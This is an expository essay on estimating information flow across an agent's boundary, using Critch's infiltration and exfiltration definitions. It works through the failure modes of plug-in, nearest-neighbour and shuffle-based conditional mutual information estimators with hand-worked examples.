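# Estimating information flow across an agent's boundary, and the limits of mutual information estimators

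## Infiltration and exfiltration as quantities to be estimated

Cell membranes, fences, and national borders separate the inside of a system from the rest of the world, but seldom completely. Information theory can measure how incomplete the separation is, because it quantifies how much one part of the world reveals about another. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) uses this measure to define the boundary of a living system. The post belongs to agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that asks what an agent is. It describes the leakiness of a boundary with two numbers, infiltration for inward flow and exfiltration for outward flow. It defines both in two lines but does not address the harder question of whether anyone could compute them for a system with many variables.

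### The world in four parts

Critch starts from W, a fully detailed description of the state of the entire world. The world moves in time steps as a Markov chain, meaning the next state depends on the past only through the present state. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state given the present one. This rule and a distribution over starting states together determine a distribution over whole histories of the world.

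The state then splits into four parts. The viscera, V, are the interior of the system, and the environment, E, is everything outside it. The boundary between them has two parts. The active boundary, A, consists of the features that the viscera mainly control, which can be read as the system's actions. The passive boundary, P, consists of the features that the environment mainly controls, which can be read as the system's perceptions. The split must be exact, meaning that the four parts together determine W, W determines each part, and nothing is counted twice. The parts need not be regions of space.

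*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language account of the same proposal, illustrates the idea with light. A lamp in the environment activates a person's eyes, which belong to the boundary, and the eyes send signals to the brain. The person then speaks or acts, and other people respond. An intact boundary rules out shortcuts, such as the environment altering the brain without going through the senses, or an onlooker reading the mind directly. Real people's boundaries do leak a little, and the account mentions airborne viruses and the faint fields that brain activity gives off. With four parts, there are four shortcuts to rule out between one time step and the next: from E to V, from E to A, from V to E, and from V to P.

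Let a prime mark the next time step. Critch's two definitions are then

Infil = Agg over t of I( (V′, A′) ; E | V, A, P )

Exfil = Agg over t of I( (P′, E′) ; V | A, P, E )

I(X;Y|Z) is conditional mutual information, the information X provides about Y once Z is known. Infiltration is the information that the next viscera and next active boundary provide about the present environment, beyond what the present viscera and boundary already provide. Exfiltration reverses the direction and measures the information provided about the viscera. Both quantities depend on the distribution of histories used to evaluate them.

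When infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, inside and outside affect each other only through A and P, which Critch calls "a perfect information boundary". A decision rule predicts V′ and A′ from V, A and P while ignoring E. Such a rule can be exactly right only when infiltration is zero, and Critch uses a "description error" to measure how far a given rule falls short.

Agg is a rule for combining the time steps into one number, and Critch allows an average, a discounted average or a maximum. The results can differ greatly. If a system takes in one bit (0.693 nats) at one step out of 1,000 and nothing at the others, the average is about 0.0007 nats and the maximum is 0.693 nats. The choice also affects what data is needed. If the same probabilities govern every step, an investigator can estimate the average by pooling all the steps of one long recording. If the steps differ from one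 another, finding the maximum requires a separate estimate at each step, and therefore many recordings of the same system.

The investigator has to supply the split into four parts. In the discussion under the post, Scott Garrabrant, whose Cartesian frames are a related formalism, objected to dividing the boundary into A and P. Critch answered that one could use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to decide how much V or E controls each feature, and assign the feature accordingly. Garrabrant still found a clean division unrealistic, since some features will seem to be controlled by both V and E, or by neither. The Shapley value would provide a rule for assigning features, but applying it requires a way to measure control. For estimation, it is simplest to take the split as given and estimate infiltration and exfiltration under it.

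### The measures behind the definitions

The standard definitions are in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a lecture chapter from 2016. Information is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural and in bits when they are base two. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

The entropy of a variable X with finitely many values is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

and it measures the average uncertainty about X before anyone observes it. A fair coin has entropy ln 2, which is 0.693 nats or one bit.

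The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions p and r over the same values is

D(p‖r) = Σ p(x) ln [ p(x) / r(x) ]

and it measures how much a forecaster loses by believing r when the truth is p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. If r gives probability zero to something that p allows, the divergence is infinite.

Mutual information compares the joint distribution of two variables with what it would be if they were independent:

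I(X;Y) = D( p(x,y) ‖ p(x)p(y) ) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after one learns Y. Mutual information is thus the average amount by which Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. Relabelling the values of either variable leaves it unchanged, so it applies to cell types as readily as to voltages.

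Conditional mutual information does the same comparison separately for each value of a third variable and averages the results:

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(z) I(X;Y|Z=z)

It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent for anyone who knows Z. A chain rule ties it to the unconditional kind, I((X,Z);Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z), and rearranging the chain rule turns each term of infiltration into a difference:

I( (V′,A′) ; E | V,A,P ) = I( (V′,A′,V,A,P) ; E ) − I( (V,A,P) ; E )

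Any method that estimates ordinary mutual information can therefore estimate infiltration, but this requires subtracting one uncertain number from another. When the system already shares a lot of information with its surroundings, both numbers are large and infiltration is the small difference between them.

The data processing inequality concerns chains X → Y → Z, in which Z depends on X only through Y. It reads

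I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

or, in words, no processing of Y can create information about X that Y did not have. It follows that if one replaces E by a coarse summary, or (V′, A′) by a coarse summary, the measured flow can only fall, as long as V, A and P stay whole in the condition.

Changing which variables are conditioned on can raise or lower the mutual information. Suppose that P is a camera that holds an exact copy of a fair coin E in the environment, and that the system stores the camera's reading, so that V′ = P. Then V′ reveals E completely, and I(V′;E) is 0.693 nats, or one bit. The infiltration is still zero, because V′ adds no information about E once P is known. An investigator who failed to record P would wrongly report one bit of infiltration.

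The opposite case is a variant of an example in the chapter by MIT OpenCourseWare. Let V be a fair coin inside the system, let E be an independent fair coin outside, and let V′ be 0 if V and E match and 1 if they differ. V′ is a fair coin independent of E, so I(V′;E) is zero. Given V, however, V′ determines E exactly, so the infiltration is one bit. The system has in effect encrypted E using V, which is why only the conditional measure is nonzero.

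### Continuous variables

For continuous quantities, integrals over densities replace the sums, and in one important case the integral has a closed form. Let X and Y be jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ. Rescaling changes nothing, so take both to have mean zero and variance one. Then Y = ρX + N, where the noise N is independent of X and has variance 1 − ρ². Given X = x, the distribution of Y has mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ², whereas someone ignorant of X would use mean zero and variance one. The divergence between these two Gaussians is

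−½ ln(1 − ρ²) + ½(ρ²x² − ρ²)

The average of x² is one, so the second term averages to zero and only the first remains. For d independent pairs, each with the same correlation, the contributions add up:

I = −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²)

This is the usual test case for estimators because one can choose d and ρ to give any positive true value, then compare a method's estimate with it. The information is 0.005 nats with d = 1 and ρ = 0.1, and 16.6 nats with d = 20 and ρ = 0.9. It grows without limit as ρ approaches one.

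That last remark points to a difficulty with the definitions themselves. Suppose the world has no noise, so that V′ and A′ are an exact function of the present state. Once V, A and P are fixed, (V′, A′) depends only on E, so the information it gives about E equals its own remaining entropy. If the function ignores E, that entropy is zero. If it varies smoothly with a continuous E, the entropy is infinite, because a real number has infinitely many digits and each of them counts. *The problem of infinite information flow* (Bian and Bollt, 2025) examines this situation for conditional mutual information and for transfer entropy, a measure of flow between time series that is closely related to infiltration, and finds that the value is typically either zero or infinite.

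Under such a rule, we can still use infiltration to distinguish a sealed boundary from a leaky one, but not a slight leak from a large one. Rounding every variable makes the value finite, but the value then depends as much on the rounding as on the system, because for a single leaking quantity it rises by about one bit with each extra binary digit kept. Infiltration is a usable number when the variables are discrete or the dynamics contain some noise. Most physical measurements do contain noise, but the amount of noise then helps determine the answer.

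### One leak, worked by hand

Let E be a fair coin, independent of V, A and P. At the next step, the viscera copy the coin with probability q, so that V′ = E. Otherwise V′ is a fresh fair coin. Nothing else leaks. Since V, A and P also play no part in producing V′, conditioning on them makes no difference, and the infiltration at this step is I(V′;E).

The two coins agree whenever V′ is a copy, and they also agree half the time when it is not. So they agree with probability q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2 and disagree with probability δ = (1 − q)/2. This makes V′ the output of what engineers call a binary symmetric channel, a line that flips each bit with probability δ, for which MIT OpenCourseWare gives

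I(V′;E) = ln 2 − h(δ), where h(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ)

The first term is the uncertainty about V′ with no observations, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after observing E. At q = 0.1 the disagreement probability is 0.45, so the flow is ln 2 − h(0.45) = 0.6931 − 0.6881, or about 0.005 nats (0.007 bits).

This flow is small for a system that copies its environment a tenth of the time, because for small q the flow is close to q²/2, so a leak one tenth as frequent carries one hundredth of the information. (The Gaussian formula behaves the same way for small ρ, which is why a correlation of 0.1 gave the same figure.) At q = 0.5 the flow is 0.131 nats, and at q = 1 it is 0.693. Even 0.005 nats may not be negligible. If a fresh coin appears at every step and the leak persists, the successive viscera take in about 5 nats, or 7 bits, about the outside over 1,000 steps.

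### The flow and the estimate

The value of 0.005 nats is a property of the probabilities, so an investigator who knows q can calculate it without observing any coins. Otherwise, the investigator has to guess it from a sample, and an estimator is a rule for making that guess.

Suppose the investigator has a sample of 100 pairs (E, V′) and puts the observed share of agreements into the formula above. On average 55 pairs agree, with a standard deviation of about 5. A sample with 60 agreements yields an estimate of 0.020 nats, four times the true value, and a sample with 50 yields zero. If the boundary is sealed, so that q = 0, 50 pairs agree on average, but an ordinary sample with 55 agreements yields 0.005 nats, the true value for the leaky system. Separating the leak from no leak by three standard deviations takes about 900 pairs. This is the easiest case, with one binary variable on each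 side, nothing to condition on, and an investigator who already knows the form of the leak.

The difficulty of the estimation depends a good deal on what the investigator has to work with. Often the investigator has only recorded trajectories of the system running without intervention, and must estimate all the probabilities from them. A biologist with footage of a bacterium in pond water is in this position.

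The programmer of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule, has a usable transition rule as well. That changes the problem, because one can write each term of infiltration as the average, over present states, of

D( p(V′,A′ | V,A,P,E) ‖ p(V′,A′ | V,A,P) )

The rule gives the left-hand distribution directly. The right-hand distribution is an average of the rule over all the environments compatible with the given V, A and P. This sum may be enormous, but finding it requires calculation rather than inference from a limited log. To be "usable" here, the rule must give the probabilities of next states. If a simulator produces next states without their probabilities, we can generate as much data as time allows, but we still have to estimate the probabilities.

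Finally, an experimenter may be able to set inputs, for instance by tossing a coin to choose the chemical in the pond water and then watching the bacterium. The experimenter then knows the input's exact distribution and has made the input independent of the bacterium's present state. A recording offers neither advantage. An experimenter can set inputs without having a transition rule, and someone may have a transition rule, such as a weather model, for a system whose inputs nobody can set.

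Whatever the access, overestimating the flow does different harm from underestimating it. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), a later post on finding agents in raw data, holds that every real boundary leaks and proposes treating a boundary as intact if it leaks no more than some small amount ε of mutual information. It argues this partly on the grounds that an agent must leak to learn from its environment. That does not hold for Critch's measure, which does not count what arrives through P as infiltration. But the proposal does not need that argument, since the concept clearly cannot apply to anything physical without some tolerance. In practice, one must then show that the flow is either above or below ε.

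Showing a breach requires a guaranteed lower bound, a number computed from the data that exceeds the true flow only with some small stated probability. If ε is 0.01 and the bound is 0.3 nats, the boundary leaks. A bound of zero is inconclusive, because a method that always returned zero would also satisfy the guarantee. Showing that a boundary is intact requires a guaranteed upper bound. An upper bound of 0.005 nats would be low enough, but one of 50 nats would be inconclusive. An estimator that tends to underestimate the flow is less likely to report a false breach, but it can make a leaking boundary appear intact. With the difference formula for infiltration, subtracting one lower bound from another can give a number above or below the true value. A guaranteed lower bound on the difference requires a lower bound on the first term and an upper bound on the second.

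Some bounds on mutual information require no data. Mutual information is never negative, and for discrete variables it never exceeds the entropy of either one. If the viscera and active boundary together consist of 1,000 binary cells, the infiltration at each step is between 0 and 693 nats. An estimator is useful only if it narrows that range.

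## Counting states, and why it fails in large worlds

The most direct way to estimate infiltration from a recording is to count. An investigator tallies how often each state occurs, divides by the number of observations N, and uses these frequencies wherever the definition calls for a probability. Statisticians call this the plug-in estimator. For conditional mutual information it reads

Î(X;Y|Z) = Σ p̂(x,y,z) ln [ p̂(x,y|z) / ( p̂(x|z) p̂(y|z) ) ]

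where a hat marks an observed frequency and the sum runs over the combinations that occurred at least once. For infiltration, X is (V′, A′), Y is E and Z is (V, A, P). If the number of possible states is fixed, the frequencies approach the probabilities as the recording grows, and the estimate approaches the true flow. *MCIR* (2026), which applies the formula to explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, warns that sparse data and bias may become substantial as the number of conditioning variables grows. For boundaries this happens almost at once.

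### The bias of counting

Frequencies in a small sample are usually more uneven than the probabilities behind them. Ten tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly five heads, and any other result has a lower entropy than the coin. The plug-in entropy is therefore too low on average. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, shows that this average shortfall equals the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the frequencies from the true probabilities. With M possible states and a large number of samples N, it is about (M − 1)/(2N) nats. The Miller–Madow correction adds that amount back, using the number of states observed in place of M.

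Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), so three shortfalls combine. If X has r values, Y has s values and every pair can occur, the bias is

[ (rs − 1) − (r − 1) − (s − 1) ] / 2N = (r − 1)(s − 1) / 2N

which is the leading term that *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives. It is positive, so independent variables appear to share information. For two coins and 100 pairs it is 0.005 nats, the same as the true flow into viscera that copy a coin a tenth of the time.

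Subtracting the bias requires knowing which pairs can occur. Paninski points out that if most pairs cannot occur, the estimate may be too low rather than too high. For instance, when Y is an exact copy of X, the mutual information is H(X), and the plug-in estimate is too low by (r − 1)/2N.

Conditioning on Z multiplies the bias by K, the number of values Z takes. A value that occurs n times contributes a bias of (r − 1)(s − 1)/2n with weight n/N, so n cancels and the total is K(r − 1)(s − 1)/2N. Each added binary variable doubles at least one of K, r and s, and a variable added to V or A doubles both K and the number of next states. If each of the four parts consists of the same number of binary cells, and every combination can occur, the formula gives the following.

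| Cells in each part | Values of (V, A, P) | Bias in nats | Steps needed for a bias of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12/N | 12,000 |
| 2 | 64 | 1,440/N | 1.4 million |
| 3 | 512 | 113,000/N | 113 million |
| 10 | 1.1 billion | 5.8 × 10¹⁷/N | 5.8 × 10²⁰ |

At a million steps per second, the last row would take about 18 million years to record.

Counting works when there are few conditions. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) uses plug-in conditional mutual information to measure how much a classifier's output reveals about a protected attribute once the true label is known. With two labels, many records fall under each condition. In a large system, an investigator can't rely on the estimates to reveal that there are too many conditions. Paninski finds that their spread stays small while their bias is large, so estimates from separate halves of a recording can agree closely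 on a wrong number, and the usual error bars will then be far too narrow.

### When no state recurs

The bias formulas assume that states occur many times over. In a large world the typical state occurs once or never. Suppose that in N observations (V′, A′) is different every time, and so is E. Each observed pair then has frequency 1/N, as does each of its two members, and the plug-in mutual information is

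Î = N × (1/N) × ln [ (1/N) / (1/N × 1/N) ] = ln N

No property of the system enters this result. A thousand observations give 6.9 nats and a million give 13.8, whether the variables are independent or identical. An investigator who measured the flow without conditioning would find a leak in every boundary. (A ceiling of similar size limits what any distribution-free lower bound can certify, for reasons that go beyond counting.)

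Infiltration is a conditional mutual information, and for it the same data produce the opposite error. If (V, A, P) is different at every step, each value of the condition is observed only once. Given that value, the joint frequency of (V′, A′) and E is one, and so are their separate frequencies, so the logarithm is ln 1 = 0 and the estimated infiltration is zero. The difference formula also gives zero, because it subtracts ln N from ln N. If a system's viscera copy 60 independent fair binary cells of the environment at every step, the true infiltration is 41.6 nats, but the estimate is still zero, and anyone using it would conclude that the boundary is intact.

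The Miller–Madow correction doesn't help. When every state is new, it adds about half a nat to each entropy. Conditional mutual information is the sum of two entropies minus two others, so the corrections cancel and the estimate stays at zero. Unconditional mutual information is the sum of two entropies minus one, so the correction raises the estimate from ln N to about ln N plus half a nat.

A somewhat longer recording can make the estimate worse. If each value of (V, A, P) occurs exactly twice, with a new environment and a new next state each time, the estimate is ln 2 whether the boundary is sealed or leaking. With n occurrences it is ln n. For a sealed boundary, the estimate starts at zero, climbs as conditions begin to recur, and falls back towards zero, the true value, only when the environments and next states recur as well. *Testing Conditional Independence on Discrete Data using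 Stochastic Complexity* (2019) describes this overestimate and notes that it arises on limited samples even when the data are completely independent. Without knowing how often states recur, one cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

Mölter and Goodhill (2020), in *Limitations to Estimating Mutual Information in Large Neural Populations*, work out how large a system must be for this to happen in a brain recording where an experimenter presents each of a few stimuli several times. They assume that for any two stimuli, some group of neurons responds to neither and fires independently at random. Two recorded patterns can match only if they match on that group, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially with the group's size. With 200 such neurons, each active 5% of the time, two samples agree on any one neuron with probability 0.905 and on all 200 with probability 2 × 10⁻⁹,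 so the chance of any repeat among 1,000 samples is about one in a thousand. When all the patterns differ, each one identifies its stimulus within the data, so the plug-in estimate of mutual information equals the entropy of the stimuli. Mölter and Goodhill stress that this holds even if none of the neurons respond to the stimuli.

They acknowledge that their assumption of independent, identically distributed noise is a simplification, since real neurons share common rhythms. But the argument still holds if there is at least a modest amount of individual noise somewhere in the system. For a boundary, a few hundred noisy cells in P would drive the estimated infiltration to zero. The investigator can't simply discard the noisy cells, because a neuron that is noise for one pair of stimuli may carry the signal for another.

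### Better ways of counting

Part of the failure comes from the plug-in formula, and statisticians have improved on it. In the early 1940s the naturalist Corbet returned from Malaya with butterflies that included 118 species caught once, 74 caught twice and 44 caught three times, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another trip would find. Counts like these, of how many states occurred once, twice and so on, contain information about the states that never occurred. In *Estimating the Unseen* (2011), Valiant and Valiant search for a distribution whose expected counts are close to the observed ones, then compute the entropy of that distribution.

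Valiant and Valiant prove that for M possible states, a sample of order M/ln M is enough to estimate the entropy to any fixed accuracy. *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (Wu and Yang, 2014) shows that the plug-in estimator needs a sample of order M. Valiant and Valiant also prove that no method can do better than M/ln M in the worst case. They construct two distributions, one close to uniform over M states and the other close to uniform over half as many. The entropies differ by nearly ln 2, but samples of smaller order than M/ln M from the two are practically indistinguishable.

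The same limit applies to infiltration. If the viscera copy the whole environment E, and E is independent of V, A and P, the infiltration is H(E), so a method that could estimate every infiltration could estimate every entropy. Testing whether the flow is exactly zero is a separate problem with its own sample sizes. The gain over plain counting is a factor of ln M, which is about 21 for 30 binary cells and 693 for 1,000. For 1,000 cells, this reduces the requirement from roughly 10³⁰¹ observations to 10²⁹⁸. These are worst cases, and a system with simple regularities may need far less data, but using those regularities requires assumptions about the system that the counts alone do not establish.

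### Rounding a world without noise

An investigator must sort the values of continuous variables into bins before counting them. In a noiseless world, the choice of bins determines the estimate, because any smooth leak from a continuous E, however faint, makes the true flow infinite. For instance, if V′ = V + 0.000001 × E, anyone who knows V and V′ exactly can recover every digit of E.

Noise makes the flow finite. Let the leak have strength c, so that V′ = V + cE + noise, where E is Gaussian with variance one and independent of V, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The infiltration is then ½ ln(1 + c²/σ²). For the leak of one millionth, this is 0.35 nats if σ is also one millionth, and 0.0000005 nats if σ is one thousandth. If the noise comes from the investigator's instrument, the result depends on the instrument as much as on the boundary.

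This problem has already arisen in research on neural networks. In a network without internal noise, the output T of each layer is an exact function of the input X. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) estimated the mutual information between X and T by binning and reported that it fell over long stretches of training, which they took as evidence that training compresses the input. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the true mutual information could not have fallen. For the smooth, strictly increasing units in question, it is infinite if X is continuous. If X ranges over a finite data set, different inputs almost always produce different outputs, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the data set throughout training. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the binned estimates converged on that entropy, ln 4,096 or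 8.3 nats, as the bins shrank.

Wide bins cause the opposite error. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) notes that if the bins are larger than the gaps between clusters of outputs, most points land in one bin and the estimate is close to zero. The binned curves measured how tightly the outputs clustered, not mutual information.

Goldfeld and colleagues obtained a meaningful quantity by changing the system itself. They added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit, so that later layers received the noisy values. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this with earlier work, in which binning or noise was only part of the measurement. In recognising handwritten digits, the network made 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5.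 The network with a little noise was therefore a fair stand-in for the original, but someone studying a cell or a national border usually cannot add noise to the system in this way.

Even when the form of the noise is known, the error bound that Goldfeld and colleagues prove grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer. For a network whose hidden layers had at most ten units, guaranteeing an error of about 0.8 nats would require 4 billion samples. In practice, they found that results stopped changing at 4 million.

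Binning can also make infiltration appear where there is none, because it discards information from the variable being conditioned on. Suppose a sensor P reads half of E, and the viscera store twice the reading, so that V′ = 2P = E. Given P, V′ adds nothing about E, and the infiltration is zero. If the investigator rounds every value down to a whole number, the rounded P no longer determines whether the rounded E is odd or even, but the rounded V′ does. If odd and even are equally likely, the investigator finds one bit of infiltration, although the true value is zero.

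### Samples drawn from a history

All the sample sizes so far assume independent observations, but each step of a recording depends on earlier ones. Logging the temperature every second for an hour gives far fewer than 3,600 independent observations. Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, analyse the consequences for correlation-based measures, including mutual information between Gaussian series. If two unrelated series each retain a fraction φ of their last value and add fresh noise, then by the variance formula they use, N steps are worth about N(1 − φ²)/(1 + φ²) independent ones. At φ = 0.95, 10,000 steps are worth about 510, and the average spurious information between the series is about twenty times what it would be if the steps were independent.

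Standard significance tests don't account for this loss. In simulations, Cliff and colleagues found that these tests could give false positives for independent series up to 100% of the time. On brain-imaging data, mutual information tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of more than 80%.

Infiltration has some protection here. In Critch's Markov world, if the boundary is sealed, the randomness in each new (V′, A′) is independent of earlier steps once V, A and P are known. But this protection requires recording all three in full. Cliff and colleagues found that Granger causality, which also conditions on a series' own past, still produced false positives when the fitted model left some of the dependence between steps unexplained. Even a long recording of a slow system may also cover only a few of its conditions. For example, a million steps recorded from a resting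 cell contain no evidence about leaks that open when the cell divides.

The rule for combining time steps can add its own error. If Agg is a maximum, the result tends to exceed the maximum of the true values, because it favors steps with large upward errors. For example, with a sealed boundary, one fair coin on each side, and 100 independent recordings, separate plug-in estimates at each of 1,000 steps average about 0.005 nats. If the errors at different steps are independent, the largest estimate is typically about 0.06 nats. This maximum shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of recordings and grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of time steps.

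One remedy is to choose the worst step using half of the recordings and estimate the flow at that step from the other half. This removes the error due to selection, but the ordinary plug-in bias remains, and the boundary may leak more at another step.

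## Nearest-neighbour estimators

Continuous measurements never repeat exactly, but some come close, and an investigator can use the distances between them to estimate density without choosing bins. The density is higher where a point's neighbours are closer. In *Estimating Mutual Information* (2004), Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger used this idea to build the estimator now called KSG, after their initials.

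### From a distance to a density

Let N points be drawn independently from an unknown density f in d dimensions. The distance between two points is their largest difference in any one coordinate (the maximum norm), so a "ball" around a point is a cube. For a given point, let ε be the side length of the cube centred on it that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour, and let p be the probability that a new point drawn from f would land in that cube.

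Nobody knows p, since it depends on f, but its average logarithm is the same for every f. To see why, note for each of the other N − 1 points how much probability lies closer to the chosen point than it does. These N − 1 amounts behave like numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and p is the k-th smallest of them. The average works out to

E[ln p] = ψ(k) − ψ(N)

where ψ is the digamma function, a relative of the logarithm suited to small counts. It starts at ψ(1) = −0.577, obeys ψ(m + 1) = ψ(m) + 1/m, and approaches ln m as m grows.

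One approximation turns this into a density. If f is roughly constant throughout the cube, then p is about f times the volume εᵈ, and so ln f is about ψ(k) − ψ(N) − d ln ε. Entropy is the average of −ln f, which gives

Ĥ = ψ(N) − ψ(k) + d × (average of ln ε over all points)

Kozachenko and Leonenko published this estimator in 1987. Its only approximation is the assumption that density is constant inside each cube, which causes most of the problems described below.

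### One radius for three entropies

Mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), but applying the formula to each term with the same k leaves errors that do not cancel. The k-th neighbour in the joint space is farther away than the k-th neighbour in X alone, so the three estimates smooth the density over different distances.

Kraskov and colleagues noticed that the formula holds for any k, and that k may differ from point to point. They therefore fix k in the joint space only. For each point, they find the distance r to its k-th joint neighbour. They then count n_x, the number of other points whose X-value lies strictly within r, and n_y, the same for Y. Finally they use n_x + 1 and n_y + 1 in place of k in the two marginal entropies. Every entropy now refers to a cube of the same width, so the terms in ln ε cancel exactly: the joint entropy contributes d_X + d_Y of them, and the marginal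 entropies contribute d_X and d_Y. What remains is

Î(X;Y) = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1) ]

Distances now only determine which points to count. The errors from uneven density also largely cancel, because they arise at the same scale in all three terms.

The cancellation is imperfect because the k-th neighbour lies at distance r in only one of the two variables, so the entropy formula is right for that variable and slightly off for the other. Kraskov and colleagues give a second version that uses a rectangle, with a separate side length for each variable. This version has somewhat larger statistical errors but smaller systematic errors, and they prefer it in very high dimensions.

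Five points are enough to show the arithmetic. With k = 1:

| Point (x, y) | Nearest joint neighbour | r | n_x | n_y | ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 1) | B | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.154 |
| B (2, 0) | A | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.154 |
| C (5, 7) | D | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.846 |
| D (9, 6) | C | 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.154 |
| E (14, 13) | D | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.846 |

Point C's nearest neighbour, for instance, is D, which is 4 away in x and 1 away in y, so r is 4. Only B is closer than 4 in x, and only D is closer than 4 in y. The last column averages 0.246, and ψ(1) + ψ(5) is 0.929, so the estimate is 0.683 nats. Pairing the same x-values with the y-values in the order 13, 6, 0, 7, 1 raises most of the counts and lowers the estimate to −0.58 nats, even though true mutual information is never negative.

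For independent variables, the estimates seem to scatter around zero. Kraskov and colleagues found no systematic error in any independent case they tried, down to a statistical precision between 0.001 and 0.0001 nats. They conjectured that the estimator is exact for independent variables, but had no proof. If they are right, it has an advantage over counting, which gives a positive flow between independent variables.

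In "Estimating Mutual Information", Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger recommend a k of 2 to 4 for general use, since a larger k reduces the scatter but widens the cubes. For testing independence, where they expect no systematic error, they allow k up to N/2.

The scale of each variable also affects the estimate. Rescaling a variable does not change the true mutual information, but it changes which points are nearest neighbours. Kraskov and colleagues found that the algorithm failed on the raw values of one heavily skewed distribution but gave excellent results after they took logarithms. Instruments that record only 12 or 16 bits also cause problems, because many points then share a coordinate. Kraskov and colleagues break these ties by adding noise of around 10⁻¹⁰.

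*Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (Mesner and Shalizi, 2019) cites a later proof that the bias falls at least about as fast as N^(−1/(d_X + d_Y)). With ten variables on each side, halving this bound on the bias requires about a million (2²⁰) times as much data.

### Adding the condition

Infiltration is conditional, and subtracting one KSG estimate from another would bring back the mismatch of scales that the shared radius removed. Frenzel and Pompe extended the shared radius to the conditional case in 2007. Let X be (V′, A′), Y be E and Z be (V, A, P). For each recorded step, find the distance r to the k-th neighbour in the space of all three together. Then count the other steps that lie strictly within r in (X, Z), in (Y, Z), and in Z alone. The estimate is

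Î(X;Y|Z) = ψ(k) + average of [ ψ(n_z + 1) − ψ(n_xz + 1) − ψ(n_yz + 1) ]

The terms in ln ε cancel as before, and so do the terms in ψ(N). In effect, among the steps whose present viscera and boundary resemble those of a given step, the formula compares how many also resemble it in what happened next, how many resemble it in environment, and how many do both. If the environment has no influence beyond Z, the share that match in both should be about the product of the two separate shares.

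This only works if there are such steps. If the five points above are given a condition Z with values 0, 20, 41, 63 and 86, each point's nearest neighbour is at least 20 away, and Z alone sets that distance. No other point is strictly closer than that in Z, so all three counts are zero, and the estimate is ψ(1) + ψ(1) − ψ(1) − ψ(1) = 0. The estimate would be zero however the x-values were paired with the y-values.

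Many conditioning variables have the same effect as widely spaced values. Suppose that Z has 100 independent coordinates, each uniform between 0 and 1, and that the recording has 1,000 steps. A typical step's nearest neighbour in Z differs from it by about 0.75 in at least one coordinate. A radius that wide takes in about 94% of the values of one further variable of the same kind, so requiring a match on that variable as well excludes almost nobody. The three counts become nearly equal, and the estimate falls towards zero. Mesner and Shalizi prove that their own estimator tends to zero as the dimension of Z grows, and say that the earlier ones do too. (Theirs differs in its treatment of ties, which lets it mix categories such as cell types with continuous readings such as voltages.)

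The formula also limits how large the estimate can be. At least k − 1 steps lie within r in the joint space, so n_xz and n_yz are both at least k − 1. Putting those minimum values into the formula gives

Î(X;Y|Z) ≤ average of ψ(n_z + 1) − ψ(k)

If k = 5 and each step has ten others with a similar condition, the estimate can't exceed 0.85 nats, however much information leaks. As with counting, a leaking boundary looks sealed when the world is large.

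### Testing for a leak by shuffling

A raw estimate of 0.02 nats, for example, is hard to interpret because no one has derived the conditional estimator's finite-sample distribution when the true value is zero. Runge (2017), in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information*, approximates this distribution by shuffling the X-values. Each shuffle gives every time step the X-value of one of its few nearest neighbours in Z, reusing values only when necessary. This breaks any direct link between X and Y but roughly preserves how each depends on Z. The p-value is the share of 1,000 such shuffles that give an estimate at least as large as the original.

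The shuffling has to be local, because when Runge exchanged values across the whole sample, the shuffled estimates were too low, which would produce false alarms. With one to three candidates (counting the step itself), the shuffled data kept too much of the original dependence, and the test lost power. Five to ten candidates worked well, with the estimator's k set to 10% to 20% of the sample size.

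Runge tested the method on 50 to 2,000 samples with one to ten conditioning variables. Its false-positive rate stayed close to the nominal level, and its power hardly fell as conditioning variables were added. These results offer limited reassurance about boundaries. In the main tests for false positives, X and Y depended on the average of the conditioning variables, whose variance shrank as more variables were added. With ten variables, the average had only a tenth as much variance as the added noise. In the tests of power, as Runge points out, the conditioning variables were independent of X and Y. In a living system, however, the next viscera depend heavily on the present viscera, and the environment is usually correlated with the passive boundary.

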